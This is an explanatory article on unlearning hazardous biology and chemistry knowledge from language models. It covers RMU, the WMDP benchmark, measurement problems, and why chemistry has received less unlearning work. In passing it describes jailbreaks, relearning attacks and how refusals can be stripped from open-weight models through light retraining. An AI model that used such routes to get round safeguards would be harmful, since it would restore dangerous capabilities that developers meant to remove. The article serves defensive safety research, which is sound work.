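# Why chemistry unlearning in language models has lagged behind biology unlearning

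## What does it mean to unlearn a hazardous subject, and how is success measured?

Machine unlearning is further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained language model without changing the rest of the model. The best-known attempt to remove dangerous knowledge this way is *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), disrupts a model's internal processing of text about the target subject. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU cut accuracy on four-choice questions about hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing scores 25%, and barely affected general knowledge. Accuracy on cybersecurity questions fell almost as far towards chance. The paper also introduced a set of chemistry questions, but Li and colleagues chose not to try RMU on chemistry. Chemistry unlearning has lagged behind biology unlearning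 since then, and there are several quite different possible explanations.

### How knowledge gets into a model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, together with fixed rules for combining them. Before training, the weights produce gibberish. During training, a program feeds the model text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Over enough text, these adjustments produce something that works like knowledge, because a model will only do well on sentences about the capital of Canada if its weights favour "Ottawa". *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) treats answering a factual question as a conditional probability, p(answer | question). A model that has the fact assigns the right answer a high probability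 when given the question.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the number of times a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. It is less clear where the model stores the fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026), summarising earlier research, places factual associations in the MLP layers, the blocks that transform the representation of each word separately. But those blocks hold a large part of all the weights, so this does little to narrow down where a particular fact is stored. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, describe facts and general patterns of language as tangled together across billions of weights. An engineer therefore cannot find and delete a single fact like a row in a table, which is why Bogen, Cooper and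 colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, warn against thinking of a model as a database.

### Leaving out, refusing and removing

The most direct remedy is to keep the text out of the model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. The resulting models did no worse on unrelated subjects, and they withstood up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on the missing material, more than ten times as many as safeguards added after training had withstood. However, a developer has to decide what to leave out before training, and removing a hazard discovered later requires training the model again. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using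 information in its prompt, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant passage.

Refusal training leaves the finished model's knowledge intact and teaches it to decline certain requests. Li and colleagues call this the primary safeguard in use, but people keep finding "jailbreaks", wordings that get a model to answer anyway. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites one exercise that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. If the developer has published the weights, an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) explains that a small amount of extra training, or a single well-chosen edit, can remove the refusals while leaving the capability intact.

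Unlearning, like refusal training, starts from a finished model. Like filtering, it aims to produce a model with little hazardous knowledge to extract, even if an attacker gets past the refusals. The Center for AI Safety makes this case for unlearning in its summary of *The WMDP Benchmark*. A developer can also apply it late, after finding a danger in testing. For downloadable models the goal must be more modest, because anyone with enough computing power can train the knowledge back in or train a new model. Proud and Fram therefore describe the practical goal as making recovery as expensive as possible.

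Researchers use the word "unlearning" loosely. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies it to some methods that train a model to refuse and others that train it to give a false answer. Bogen and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call unlearning in generative models makes certain outputs less likely but guarantees nothing about what knowledge remains in the model. That seems right as a description of current methods. A method's name is therefore weak evidence that it removes knowledge rather than withholding it, and researchers have to test for the difference by measuring what a determined person can still extract.

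Removing knowledge from a model also denies it to legitimate users such as vaccine researchers, whereas a developer can lift a refusal for users it trusts. Li and colleagues propose running two versions, an unlearned model for the public and the original for vetted professionals.

### Forget set, retain set and collateral loss

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget the plot of one fantasy novel but stay good at fantasy. The developer gathers text that represents the plot, such as the book itself, chapter summaries and reviews that give away the ending. This is the forget set, and further training makes the model fail on it. The retain set represents what the model should keep, perhaps other fantasy novels and a good deal of ordinary prose, and training pushes the model to keep its old behaviour on that text. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) did something close to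 this with J.K. Rowling's series, and the altered model named Harry Potter's two best friends as a talking cat and a dragon.

Any harmless knowledge that disappears along with the target is collateral loss. If the model now confuses the plots of other books about wizard schools, or writes worse dialogue, unlearning has also removed something worth keeping.

The forget set is only a sample of the text that conveys the knowledge to be removed. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that the literature conflates. Suppose a model is meant to forget the plot of a novel. Untraining aims for the model that would have resulted from training on the same data without the forget set. Unlearning aims for the model that would have resulted if every passage conveying the plot had been left out. If the forget set contains only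 the novel, and the training data also includes several hundred fan pages, perfect untraining leaves knowledge of the plot largely intact, because the model could have learned it from the fan pages.

With a hazardous subject the goal is unlearning proper, and nobody can write out S* in full. The method therefore has to generalise from examples, and it can remove too little or too much. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with Spiderman. If a developer deletes only the copyrighted pictures, photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes remain, but deleting everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue removes far more than anyone wanted. A subject is easier to remove when it is clearly separate from related knowledge, and much of the dispute about hazardous chemistry is over whether it is.

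In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) write that a successful method should remove the knowledge however someone phrases the question, and leave unrelated abilities intact. The result should also survive attacks and attempts at retraining, and the method should need only a tolerable amount of computing. They add that, whatever the forget set, a model may reconstruct what it lost by recombining harmless knowledge that it kept.

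### Testing for dangerous knowledge without publishing it

To test whether unlearning has worked, researchers need questions about the dangerous subject, but a public list of such questions could help an attacker. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is an attempt to avoid this problem. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI convened a consortium of academics and technical consultants, who wrote 3,668 four-choice questions at a cost of over $200,000. There are 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, 1,987 in WMDP-Cyber and 408 in WMDP-Chem.

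The questions deliberately stop short of the most dangerous material, and Li and colleagues describe them as covering its precursors, neighbours and components. In biology, many concern earlier steps, on the reasoning that a model without that knowledge will also lack much of what builds on it. In cybersecurity, they concern the components of an attack. Hazard varies widely between questions within a chemistry topic, so the question writers looked for ones close to the most dangerous material. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two more then judged whether the biology and chemistry questions were too sensitive to release.

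There is some direct evidence that a proxy of this kind tracks hazardous knowledge in biology. The reviewers had removed 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues kept these as a private test. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The private set contained no chemistry questions, so the equivalent claim for WMDP-Chem rests on the judgement of the people who wrote that benchmark.

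A low WMDP score is more informative than a high one, because a model that fails the test probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need. A high-scoring model may still be unable to combine the facts it knows.

Because guessing earns 25%, the raw fall in a score can mislead. A fairer figure is the share of above-chance accuracy removed:

share removed = (score before − score after) / (score before − 25)

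On biology, RMU removed (63.7 − 31.2) / (63.7 − 25), or 84%, of the model's above-chance score. Zephyr-7B starts at only 45.8% on WMDP-Chem, so even a fall all the way to the 25% expected from guessing would be 20.8 points, compared with the 32.5 points RMU took off biology. Comparing raw falls would therefore make chemistry look resistant to unlearning even if it were not.

Even the 25% floor is unreliable. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, without any knowledge of biology. A model that had lost only its knowledge of biology could still use that cue. RMU's 31.2% is well below 46%, which suggests that the method not only deletes facts but also disrupts how the model handles biological text in general. To remove such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which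 left 868.

A model can also score poorly on a test while retaining the knowledge being tested. Proud and Fram applied RMU to harmless geography facts. After their deepest edits, the model was right only about half the time when they ranked candidate answers by how likely it was to complete a sentence with each one. When they instead asked the same model a yes-or-no question about each candidate, the true answer ranked first for every fact they tested. These edits also did more collateral damage than the experimenters had allowed, so they were not successful unlearning by any standard. Still, the result suggests that a single question format is not a reliable measure of what knowledge remains in the weights.

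### Checking what the model has kept

Researchers usually check whether unlearning has damaged a model's other knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, history, philosophy and the sciences. After RMU removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, the model's overall MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. Researchers still use WMDP and MMLU together. For example, *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses both, along with the same Zephyr model.

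An average over MMLU's 57 subjects can hide a drop in one of them. Li and colleagues also used RMU to unlearn some harmless MMLU subjects, then tested the model on the subject most closely related to each.

| Subject removed | Its score, before and after | Neighbour to be kept | Neighbour's score, before and after | Whole MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 | 58.6 → 55.0 |
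| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 | 58.6 → 54.5 |

The model unlearned economics fairly cleanly, but unlearning law also lowered its score in jurisprudence by 34 points, even though the experimenters meant to keep that subject. The overall scores after the two operations differ by half a point. The MMLU average can therefore stay steady despite heavy damage to subjects closely related to the target. For a subject like chemistry, damage to these related areas would matter most, because they include medicine and most of industry.

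### Two meanings of "lagged"

The claim that chemistry unlearning lags behind biology unlearning can mean that researchers have attempted it less often, or that their attempts removed a smaller share of the hazardous knowledge or lost more of what they wanted to keep. The original RMU results show why these meanings should be kept separate. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score but left its WMDP-Chem score unchanged at 45.8%. Li and colleagues had built forget sets only for biology and cybersecurity, so this result does not show that the method fails on chemistry. Researchers may have made fewer attempts because of other priorities, caution or a lack of suitable text, none of which would make chemistry harder to remove. Evidence on difficulty has to come from experiments that try to remove chemistry knowledge from a model and measure both the share removed and the damage to related knowledge.

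## How does representation misdirection work, and what did it achieve in biology?

RMU alters the intermediate numbers that a model computes when it processes hazardous text, so that the rest of the model can do little with them. It does not train the model to refuse or to give wrong answers. In 2024, it removed most of the hazardous biology knowledge from three open models and lowered their general scores slightly. It also removed almost all knowledge of introductory virology from two of them.

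### The forget loss and the retain loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers (32 in Zephyr-7B). Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called the token's activation, which the next layer takes as input. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes representation misdirection as an intervention in how knowledge passes through these layers.

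RMU starts with two copies of the model, one that stays frozen and one that training changes. Li and colleagues draw a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, with as many entries as an activation, and scale it to a length of 1. (The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares.) The result, u, is a direction with no particular meaning, and it stays the same throughout training. Multiplying u by a constant c gives a target, c·u, whose length is c.

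The forget loss is the squared distance between that target and the updated model's activations on hazardous text:

forget loss = average over tokens of ‖updated activation − c·u‖²

The retain loss uses harmless text, and compares the updated model with the frozen one:

retain loss = average over tokens of ‖updated activation − frozen activation‖²

Training then changes the weights to lower a weighted sum of the two:

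total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The first term pushes the activations for every hazardous token towards the same arbitrary point. The second keeps the activations for harmless tokens close to their original values, and α sets the weight of the penalty for changing them. To remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge together, Li and colleagues alternate updates on biology text with updates on cybersecurity text.

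Both losses are computed at a single layer, ℓ, and training updates only the MLP blocks in layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ. Earlier research places much of a model's factual knowledge in MLP blocks. Layers after ℓ don't affect the losses, so the program can skip them, which saves a good deal of memory. For Zephyr-7B the settings are ℓ = 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1200. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) timed the training at about a minute and a half on this model.

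Representation misdirection does not train the model on the WMDP questions. Its biology forget set consists of research papers, so a fall in the WMDP-Bio score means that unlearning on those papers also damaged the model's ability to answer the questions.

### One step by hand

Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, and u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. With c = 6.5, the target is (3.9, 5.2).

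If a token from a hazardous paper has activation (1.0, −0.5), it misses the target by (−2.9, −5.7), so its forget loss is 8.41 + 32.49 = 40.9. The retain loss is zero at this point because the updated model is still identical to the frozen one. If one training step then moves the activation a fifth of the way to the target, to (1.58, 0.64), the forget loss drops to 26.2 and the length of the activation grows from 1.1 to 1.7.

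Training can only move activations by changing weights, however, and the same weights also process harmless text. Suppose a token from an encyclopedia article had activation (0.8, 0.3) and the step shifted it to (0.9, 0.35). Its retain loss is 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0125, which becomes 15 when multiplied by an α of 1200. The total loss is now 41.2, slightly worse than before the step. If the harmless token had moved only half as far, the penalty would have been 3.75 and the total 29.9, a clear improvement.

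Training therefore favours changes that shift the model's representations of hazardous text a lot and those of harmless text hardly at all. This is possible only to the extent that the model already processes the two kinds of text differently.

### Why inflated activations spoil the later layers

Li and colleagues report that large activations in the early layers make it hard for later layers to process a text. They found this experimentally and do not derive it, but the two-number example suggests a reason. If a second hazardous token has activation (0.2, 0.9), the distance between the two tokens' activations is initially greater than the length of either, and later layers use that difference to tell the tokens apart. Once training has closed nine tenths of the distance to the target, the activations are (3.61, 4.63) and (3.53, 4.77), which differ by less than 3% of their length. Each later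 layer rescales its input to a standard size before working on it, which shrinks the remaining difference along with everything else. The result is mostly c·u, which carries no information about the text.

In measurements on Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion weights, activations on hazardous text grew very large after around 200 training steps, while those on ordinary biology and computing text stayed close to their original size.

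The choice of an early layer also matters, because a change there affects every later layer. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used their own unlearning method to compare edits at different layers of a small model that had memorised facts about invented authors. Edits to layers 18–23 left most of the unwanted answers intact. Edits to layers 1–6 removed far more, but also cut the model's score on the authors it was supposed to remember, from 0.93 to 0.67. Edits to the middle layers gave the best balance. RMU uses a fairly early layer, 7 out of 32, which presumably works because of its heavy retain penalty.

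In the first release of their work, Li and colleagues used a method called CUT, which steered activations on hazardous text in a "novice-like" direction, meant to make the model read the text like someone who knew nothing about the subject. Further experiments showed that CUT worked because it made the activations larger, and that a random direction with the same length worked just as well. RMU therefore uses a random direction. It needs no description of what ignorance of a subject looks like, which in principle makes it easy to apply to new subjects.

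The right length varies between models. Li and colleagues chose c = 6.5 for Zephyr-7B but 300 for both Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant, Adaptive RMU, that deals with this by setting the target's length to a multiple of the length of the token's original activation.

### The 2024 results

Li and colleagues applied RMU to all three models, removing biology and cybersecurity knowledge together. The biology scores before and after RMU were as follows.

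| Model | WMDP-Bio | Share of above-chance accuracy removed | Whole MMLU | MMLU virology | MMLU college biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 84% | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 68.1 → 63.2 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 89% | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 88.9 → 84.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 82% | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 82.6 → 81.3 |

Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B scored higher than Zephyr-7B on hazardous biology questions before unlearning. After unlearning, Yi-34B still scored slightly closer to the level of random guessing than Zephyr-7B did, while Mixtral-8x7B scored slightly further from it.

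Three older methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr-7B. LLMU trains a model away from the forget text and towards random answers. It left WMDP-Bio at 59.5% yet lowered MMLU to 44.7%. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to diverge from the original's outputs on the forget set and match them on the retain set. It reached 43.8% on WMDP-Bio, with MMLU at 51.2%. SSD shrinks the weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. It reached 50.2% on WMDP-Bio, with MMLU at 40.7%. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Zephyr-7B scored 7.33 before unlearning and 7.10 after RMU. It scored 1.00 after LLMU and 1.43 after SCRUB, which means it could barely hold a conversation.

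These baselines were weak. SCRUB and SSD come from image classification, and Li and colleagues had to adapt them to text. They point out that SCRUB does badly when the forget set holds only a fraction of the relevant training data, which is always the case with a hazardous subject. The comparison shows little more than that RMU was a large advance on what existed in early 2024.

Li and colleagues also looked for knowledge that the multiple-choice scores might have missed. They trained simple classifiers called linear probes to read the correct answer from the activations at each layer, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for a jailbreak against Yi-34B, using one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search broke the original model in under 50 steps but still drew only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. Two questions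 make a very small test, and Li and colleagues concede that a method that edits only three layers may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

### What went missing along with the hazard

RMU severely reduced accuracy on subjects close to its target, but the damage faded quickly as subjects became less related. Zephyr-7B lost 84% of its above-chance accuracy on the hazardous biology that RMU targeted and 97% on the introductory virology that RMU was meant to preserve. Its virology score fell to 25.9%, within a point of guessing. Yi-34B lost all of its above-chance accuracy on virology. On college biology, Zephyr-7B lost only 11% of its above-chance accuracy.

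Much of this is due to the retain set. Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles on many subjects. The retain loss protects the activations that these articles produce, but few of the articles resemble a virology textbook. RMU can therefore push the activations for a sentence about viral replication towards c·u while barely raising the retain loss, so little in training counteracts the push. Li and colleagues write that RMU with this retain set "cannot determine exactly what knowledge to unlearn and retain".

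Li and colleagues built a retain set of harmless biology from general biology papers, using keywords to screen out hazardous topics, but found that RMU worked better without it. A paper on a dangerous virus and a paper on a harmless one share most of their vocabulary and much of their reasoning, so they produce similar activations. The forget loss pulls those activations towards the target, while the retain loss, multiplied by 1200, pulls them back. Li and colleagues describe the result as relearning, because training on the harmless papers restores what the forget set is removing. RMU works with a retain set unlike the forget set, but it also removes harmless knowledge. A more similar retain set can make the removal more precise, though less complete.

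More recent tests find damage even where MMLU shows little. For *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 100 harmless biology questions on the same 25 topics as the hazardous ones. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's score on these questions fell from 98% to 47%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.7% to 57.6% and its score on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions from 72.0% to 69.2%. The drop on the new questions is large, though its exact size deserves some caution. A human expert checked the test's cybersecurity questions, but nobody with the right expertise checked the biology ones, and a starting score of 98% from a small model suggests that they are easier than the "expert-level" label implies.

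The damage also depends on what else is in the prompt. Ling and colleagues asked an RMU-treated Zephyr-7B which pigment makes plants green, and it correctly answered chlorophyll. When they added a preface mentioning biosecurity, the model answered "This is a saaaa". In a larger test, they placed a WMDP question before each ordinary MMLU question and marked only the MMLU answer. The original model scored 55.9% and the RMU model 29.5%. This is expected from the mechanism, because hazardous words inflate the activations and degrade everything the model computes from them, whatever the question. A hospital microbiologist who asks harmless questions full of pathogen names would get a much worse model than the MMLU average suggests.

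### Biology unlearning in 2026

Researchers still use RMU as the baseline for new unlearning methods. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses it as the example of a state-of-the-art unlearning safeguard. Three recent papers each tested a new method and RMU on Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023. Each table cell gives the WMDP-Bio score first and the MMLU score second.

| Paper and its new method | Original model | New method | RMU, as rerun |
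|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, RA² | 63.7 / 58.1 | 29.8 / 56.6 | 28.6 / 56.5 |
| *Distinguishable Deletion*, EUA | 64.6 / 58.5 | 25.7 / 52.6 | 25.6 / 49.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, UUE-L | 64.5 / 60.8 | 35.8 / 49.3 | 40.9 / 42.4 |

RMU pushes the activations of all hazardous tokens towards one random point. RA² keeps this general design but pulls each token's activations towards the most similar ones that harmless text produces. EUA trains the model to have no confident answer on forget text and adds a refusal when its confidence is low. UUE-L restricts its edits to directions in activation space that harmless text hardly uses.

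On the two standard scores, the best of these results is not much better than RMU's from 2024. RA² removes 88% of above-chance biology accuracy and lowers MMLU by 1.5 points, while RMU originally removed 84% and lowered MMLU by one point. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also avoids the directions that harmless text uses, and trains the model to give a safe replacement answer. The paper reports that accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to near the level of guessing, and that MMLU held up better than with the older methods it tested, both overall and in subjects close to the hazardous ones, but a learned replacement answer may only hide the knowledge.

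Progress has been clearer on the damage close to the target. In the test that puts a WMDP question before an ordinary one, RA² scored 42.2% against RMU's 29.5%. Ling and colleagues then reversed the direction of their method, so that it pushed hazardous tokens away from harmless activations instead of towards them. Biology and MMLU scores barely changed, at 29.5% and 57.1%, but the score on the ordinary questions fell to 24.0%. When they varied the direction gradually, pushing away made the model forget somewhat more and left MMLU almost flat, but did far more damage to its answers to ordinary questions asked next to hazardous text. The direction therefore mainly affects what else the model loses. Researchers have started to test for this nearby damage more often. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which proposes labelling hazardous knowledge instead of erasing it, compares its approach with RMU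 and three other unlearning methods on MMLU virology, a neighbouring subject.

In the last column of the table, MMLU after unlearning ranges from 42.4% to 56.5% for the same method on the same model, compared with 57.1% in the original paper, so all such figures should be read with caution. Wang and colleagues say that their MMLU score concentrates on subjects near biosecurity and cybersecurity, which may explain part of their low figure. It cannot explain their result on Yi-34B, where RMU reduced WMDP-Bio only to 51.2%, compared with 30.7% for Li and colleagues, although MMLU ended at 70.6% in both cases.

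Much of the variation probably comes from tuning. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *UnlearningSoup* that small changes in settings can change unlearning results dramatically, that finding a good configuration can take up to seven rounds of trial and error, and that it often fails to carry over to another model or dataset. They suggest averaging the weights of several unlearned models as a less demanding alternative. Their best version of Zephyr-7B scored 25.9% on biology and cybersecurity combined, down from 52.8%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 54.1%.

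Newer models also seem to lose more general knowledge during unlearning. On Qwen3-8B, a more recent open model from Alibaba, Ling and colleagues found that RMU cut WMDP-Bio from 76.2% to 36.3% but also cut MMLU from 72.9% to 57.3%. RA² did better, lowering WMDP-Bio to 31.0% and MMLU to 66.6%, still a loss of more than six points on MMLU. Diamant and colleagues found that RMU lowered the MMLU score of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, by 20 points. RMU's inventors searched for good settings on each of their three models, so their 2024 figures are better read as what careful tuning can achieve than as what a new user should expect. A poor chemistry result from a single attempt could therefore easily be due to the settings rather than the subject.

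None of these methods removes the material permanently, since further training on it can bring it back. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found this for every unlearning method it tested. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found it even with added protection, though to a lesser degree.

### What a subject has to supply

Biology gave RMU three things that another subject may or may not offer.

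The first is a forget corpus, which needs enough text about the hazardous material, and little enough about anything else, that its activations represent the knowledge to be removed. This text is the method's only source of information about the hazard. If it is mostly ordinary science with a few dangerous details, RMU will disrupt the model's knowledge of ordinary science, because most of the tokens are about that.

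RMU also needs a retain corpus that differs from the forget corpus but still covers what people want to keep. The more vocabulary and reasoning the hazardous material shares with useful work, the more these demands conflict. The retain corpus is necessary. When Ling and colleagues switched off the retain term in RA², the biology score fell to 24.0%, but MMLU fell to 26.8%, so the model had lost practically everything the exam tests.

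Unlearning will remove some neighbouring knowledge in any case, so it needs to be knowledge that people can do without. The extent of the damage varies by subject. Li and colleagues tried to remove physics from Zephyr-7B while keeping mathematics. Physics fell from 38.8% to 27.0% and mathematics from 34.6% to 29.2%. The model had scored only 9.6 points above guessing in mathematics, so the 5.4-point loss removed more than half of its measurable ability. For biology, Li and colleagues argue that some knowledge is mainly offensive, such as the history of weapons programmes, and that a model can lose it without much harm to general biology or to work on countermeasures. Their virology scores show that RMU also damaged knowledge beyond this. Whether that loss was acceptable depends on who uses a model for virology and what else they could use, which no benchmark measures.

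## Was chemistry left out by choice?

Li and colleagues left chemistry out by choice in 2024. They considered WMDP-Chem useful for measuring hazard, but were "more uncertain" whether removing the knowledge would justify the damage to a model's general abilities. They therefore applied RMU only to biology and cybersecurity, and ran no chemistry experiment to check their judgement. Later papers have mostly kept to the same two subjects, usually without giving a reason, and probably more out of habit than because of any view about chemistry.

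### The stated reason

Li and colleagues give their explanation in a single sentence, without estimating how much general ability a model would lose or saying which abilities they were worried about. They could have run a rough test using the method from their side experiments on economics, law and physics, where they cut openly licensed textbooks into paragraphs and used those as forget sets. For those experiments, they chose subjects that were fairly separate from the rest of MMLU and had enough test questions. Physics overlaps a good deal with other sciences, so overlap alone did not stop them from trying a subject. They do not say whether they considered chemistry.

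Their discussion of the benchmark's wider effects comes closer to a reason for leaving chemistry out. They regard some hazardous biology as mainly offensive, and conclude that WMDP-Bio may therefore be the best part of the benchmark for reducing risk through unlearning. But the passage compares biology only with cybersecurity, so it doesn't show whether they thought hazardous chemistry lacked a similar, mainly offensive part.

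The make-up of WMDP-Chem gives some support to the worry that unlearning chemistry would also remove useful knowledge. Of the benchmark's 408 questions, 127 fall under "general knowledge", which Li and colleagues define as fundamental science about the target materials and their properties. Firefighters and industrial safety officers may need some of the same science, so a method that removed all of it could make a model less useful to them.

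Cybersecurity counts against this explanation. Li and colleagues say that most cybersecurity knowledge serves both attackers and defenders, but they unlearned it anyway, so usefulness to defenders can't have been enough to rule a subject out. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's computer security questions fell from 65% to 45%, halving its above-chance accuracy, while its score on college computer science fell only from 50% to 49%. Li and colleagues reported the damage to computer security as a shortcoming for future methods to fix, not as a reason to leave the subject alone.

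Low starting scores are a poor explanation for leaving out chemistry while keeping cybersecurity. Before any unlearning, Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B, Mixtral-8x7B and OpenAI's GPT-4 all scored higher on WMDP-Chem than on WMDP-Cyber. GPT-4 scored 64.7% on chemistry and 55.3% on cybersecurity, while Yi-34B scored 58.6% and 49.7%. The two tests may differ in difficulty, so these scores don't prove that the models knew more dangerous chemistry than dangerous computing.

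Li and colleagues may have expected unlearning to damage ordinary chemistry knowledge more than it damaged ordinary computing knowledge. That is a reasonable guess, and "more uncertain" describes it fairly. But it is much weaker than a finding that chemistry unlearning fails, and citing it as one would be a mistake.

### What happened to chemistry when nobody aimed at it

Li and colleagues did measure WMDP-Chem after unlearning the other two subjects. The scores hardly changed.

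| Model | WMDP-Chem, before and after RMU | Net change, in questions | Whole MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 45.8 → 45.8 | 0 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 58.6 → 55.4 | about 13 of 408 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 55.2 → 54.7 | about 2 of 408 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The forget sets contained biology papers and GitHub passages about hacking, but no chemistry. An unlearning method should leave subjects it doesn't target intact, so the unchanged chemistry scores show that the method was precise, not that it failed.

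The RMU training run that left Zephyr-7B's chemistry score unchanged also removed almost all of its knowledge of introductory virology. The model must therefore rely on fairly distinct knowledge for questions about chemical weapons and for papers on dangerous viruses. This does not settle whether its knowledge of hazardous chemistry is distinct from its knowledge of ordinary chemistry, which matters much more for anyone trying to remove only the hazardous part.

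Yi-34B's 3.2-point drop might be a small spillover, or it might be noise, since a score on 408 questions has a sampling error of roughly 2.5 points. The model lost about 10% of its above-chance accuracy in chemistry and 4% on MMLU, so the effect is minor even if the drop is spillover.

Li and colleagues applied the older methods to Zephyr-7B with the same two targets. For contrast, the next table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that each method removed, calculated from their scores.

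| Method | Biology (target) | Cybersecurity (target) | Chemistry (not a target) | Whole MMLU (to be kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 11% | 24% | 21% | 40% |
| SCRUB | 51% | 25% | 26% | 21% |
| SSD | 35% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| RMU | 84% | 83% | 0% | 3% |

SSD lowered the model's WMDP-Chem score from 45.8% to 33.8%, the lowest of any method in the paper. However, it also sharply lowered the model's MMLU score, and it removed a larger share of chemistry than of biology, even though biology was a target and chemistry was not. The chemistry loss was part of general damage to the model.

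A low WMDP-Chem score is therefore easy to get, and is little evidence of targeted unlearning without the MMLU score. If both scores fall by similar proportions, the method has probably not isolated anything specific to hazardous chemistry. A convincing result would resemble RMU's in biology, with a large drop on the target benchmark and a small one elsewhere.

After RMU, Yi-34B has lost nearly all its measurable hazardous biology knowledge, but it still scores 55.4% on hazardous chemistry, almost ten points more than Zephyr-7B scored before any unlearning. Describing such a model as "unlearned on WMDP" would be misleading, since it still has hazardous knowledge of chemistry, one of the benchmark's three subjects.

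### What later papers did

Three papers from 2026 that state which parts of WMDP they used give some idea of later practice, but they are not a random sample and are too few to estimate a proportion.

Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, propose a way to make unlearning more selective within each sentence. Their method applies the strongest unlearning to words where the model has many plausible continuations, such as names, and much weaker unlearning to predictable words such as "the". They describe all of WMDP, including its 408 chemistry questions, then say they will run experiments on the cybersecurity and biology parts. They give no reason for leaving out chemistry.

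In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) study whether unlearned knowledge comes back during a conversation. They focus on the biology and cybersecurity subsets, which they call "high-risk". The label may imply that chemistry is less risky, but they do not argue that it is.

Yang and colleagues, who look for good unlearned models by averaging the weights of several, chose to leave chemistry out of their scoring. Their forget score combines only accuracy on biology and cybersecurity, so erasing a model's hazardous chemistry knowledge would not by itself change the score.

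None of the three papers targets chemistry, and none explains the omission beyond Pan and Wang's two-word label. Some other methods were tested on chemistry, notably TAR in 2024 and LOCUS in November 2026.

These researchers seem unlikely to have skipped chemistry for the reason Li and colleagues gave, because they accept very large losses of general ability when they work on biology. Koh and colleagues tuned every method until the model's MMLU score was near 35%, so that they could compare how much biology knowledge each one removed for the same drop in MMLU. The original model, StableLM Zephyr 3B, had scored 45.0%, so the tuning removed about half of its above-chance accuracy. At that MMLU score, their own method lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 53.0% to 36.5%, a loss of 59% of above-chance accuracy.

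Yang and colleagues report something similar for one of their baselines, which trains a model away from the forget text while training it normally on the retain text. After tuning, this baseline lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score from 58.5% to 44.4%. Losses this large are acceptable in a paper that compares methods, though no developer would release a model with that much damage. Researchers who accepted such losses when unlearning biology had no obvious reason to avoid chemistry because of them.

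### Why the habit persisted

Inertia better explains why the later papers left chemistry out. Li and colleagues published questions, training text, code and finished models for the subjects they had unlearned, so researchers can use these to test a new idea on biology. Chemistry has questions but no public forget corpus.

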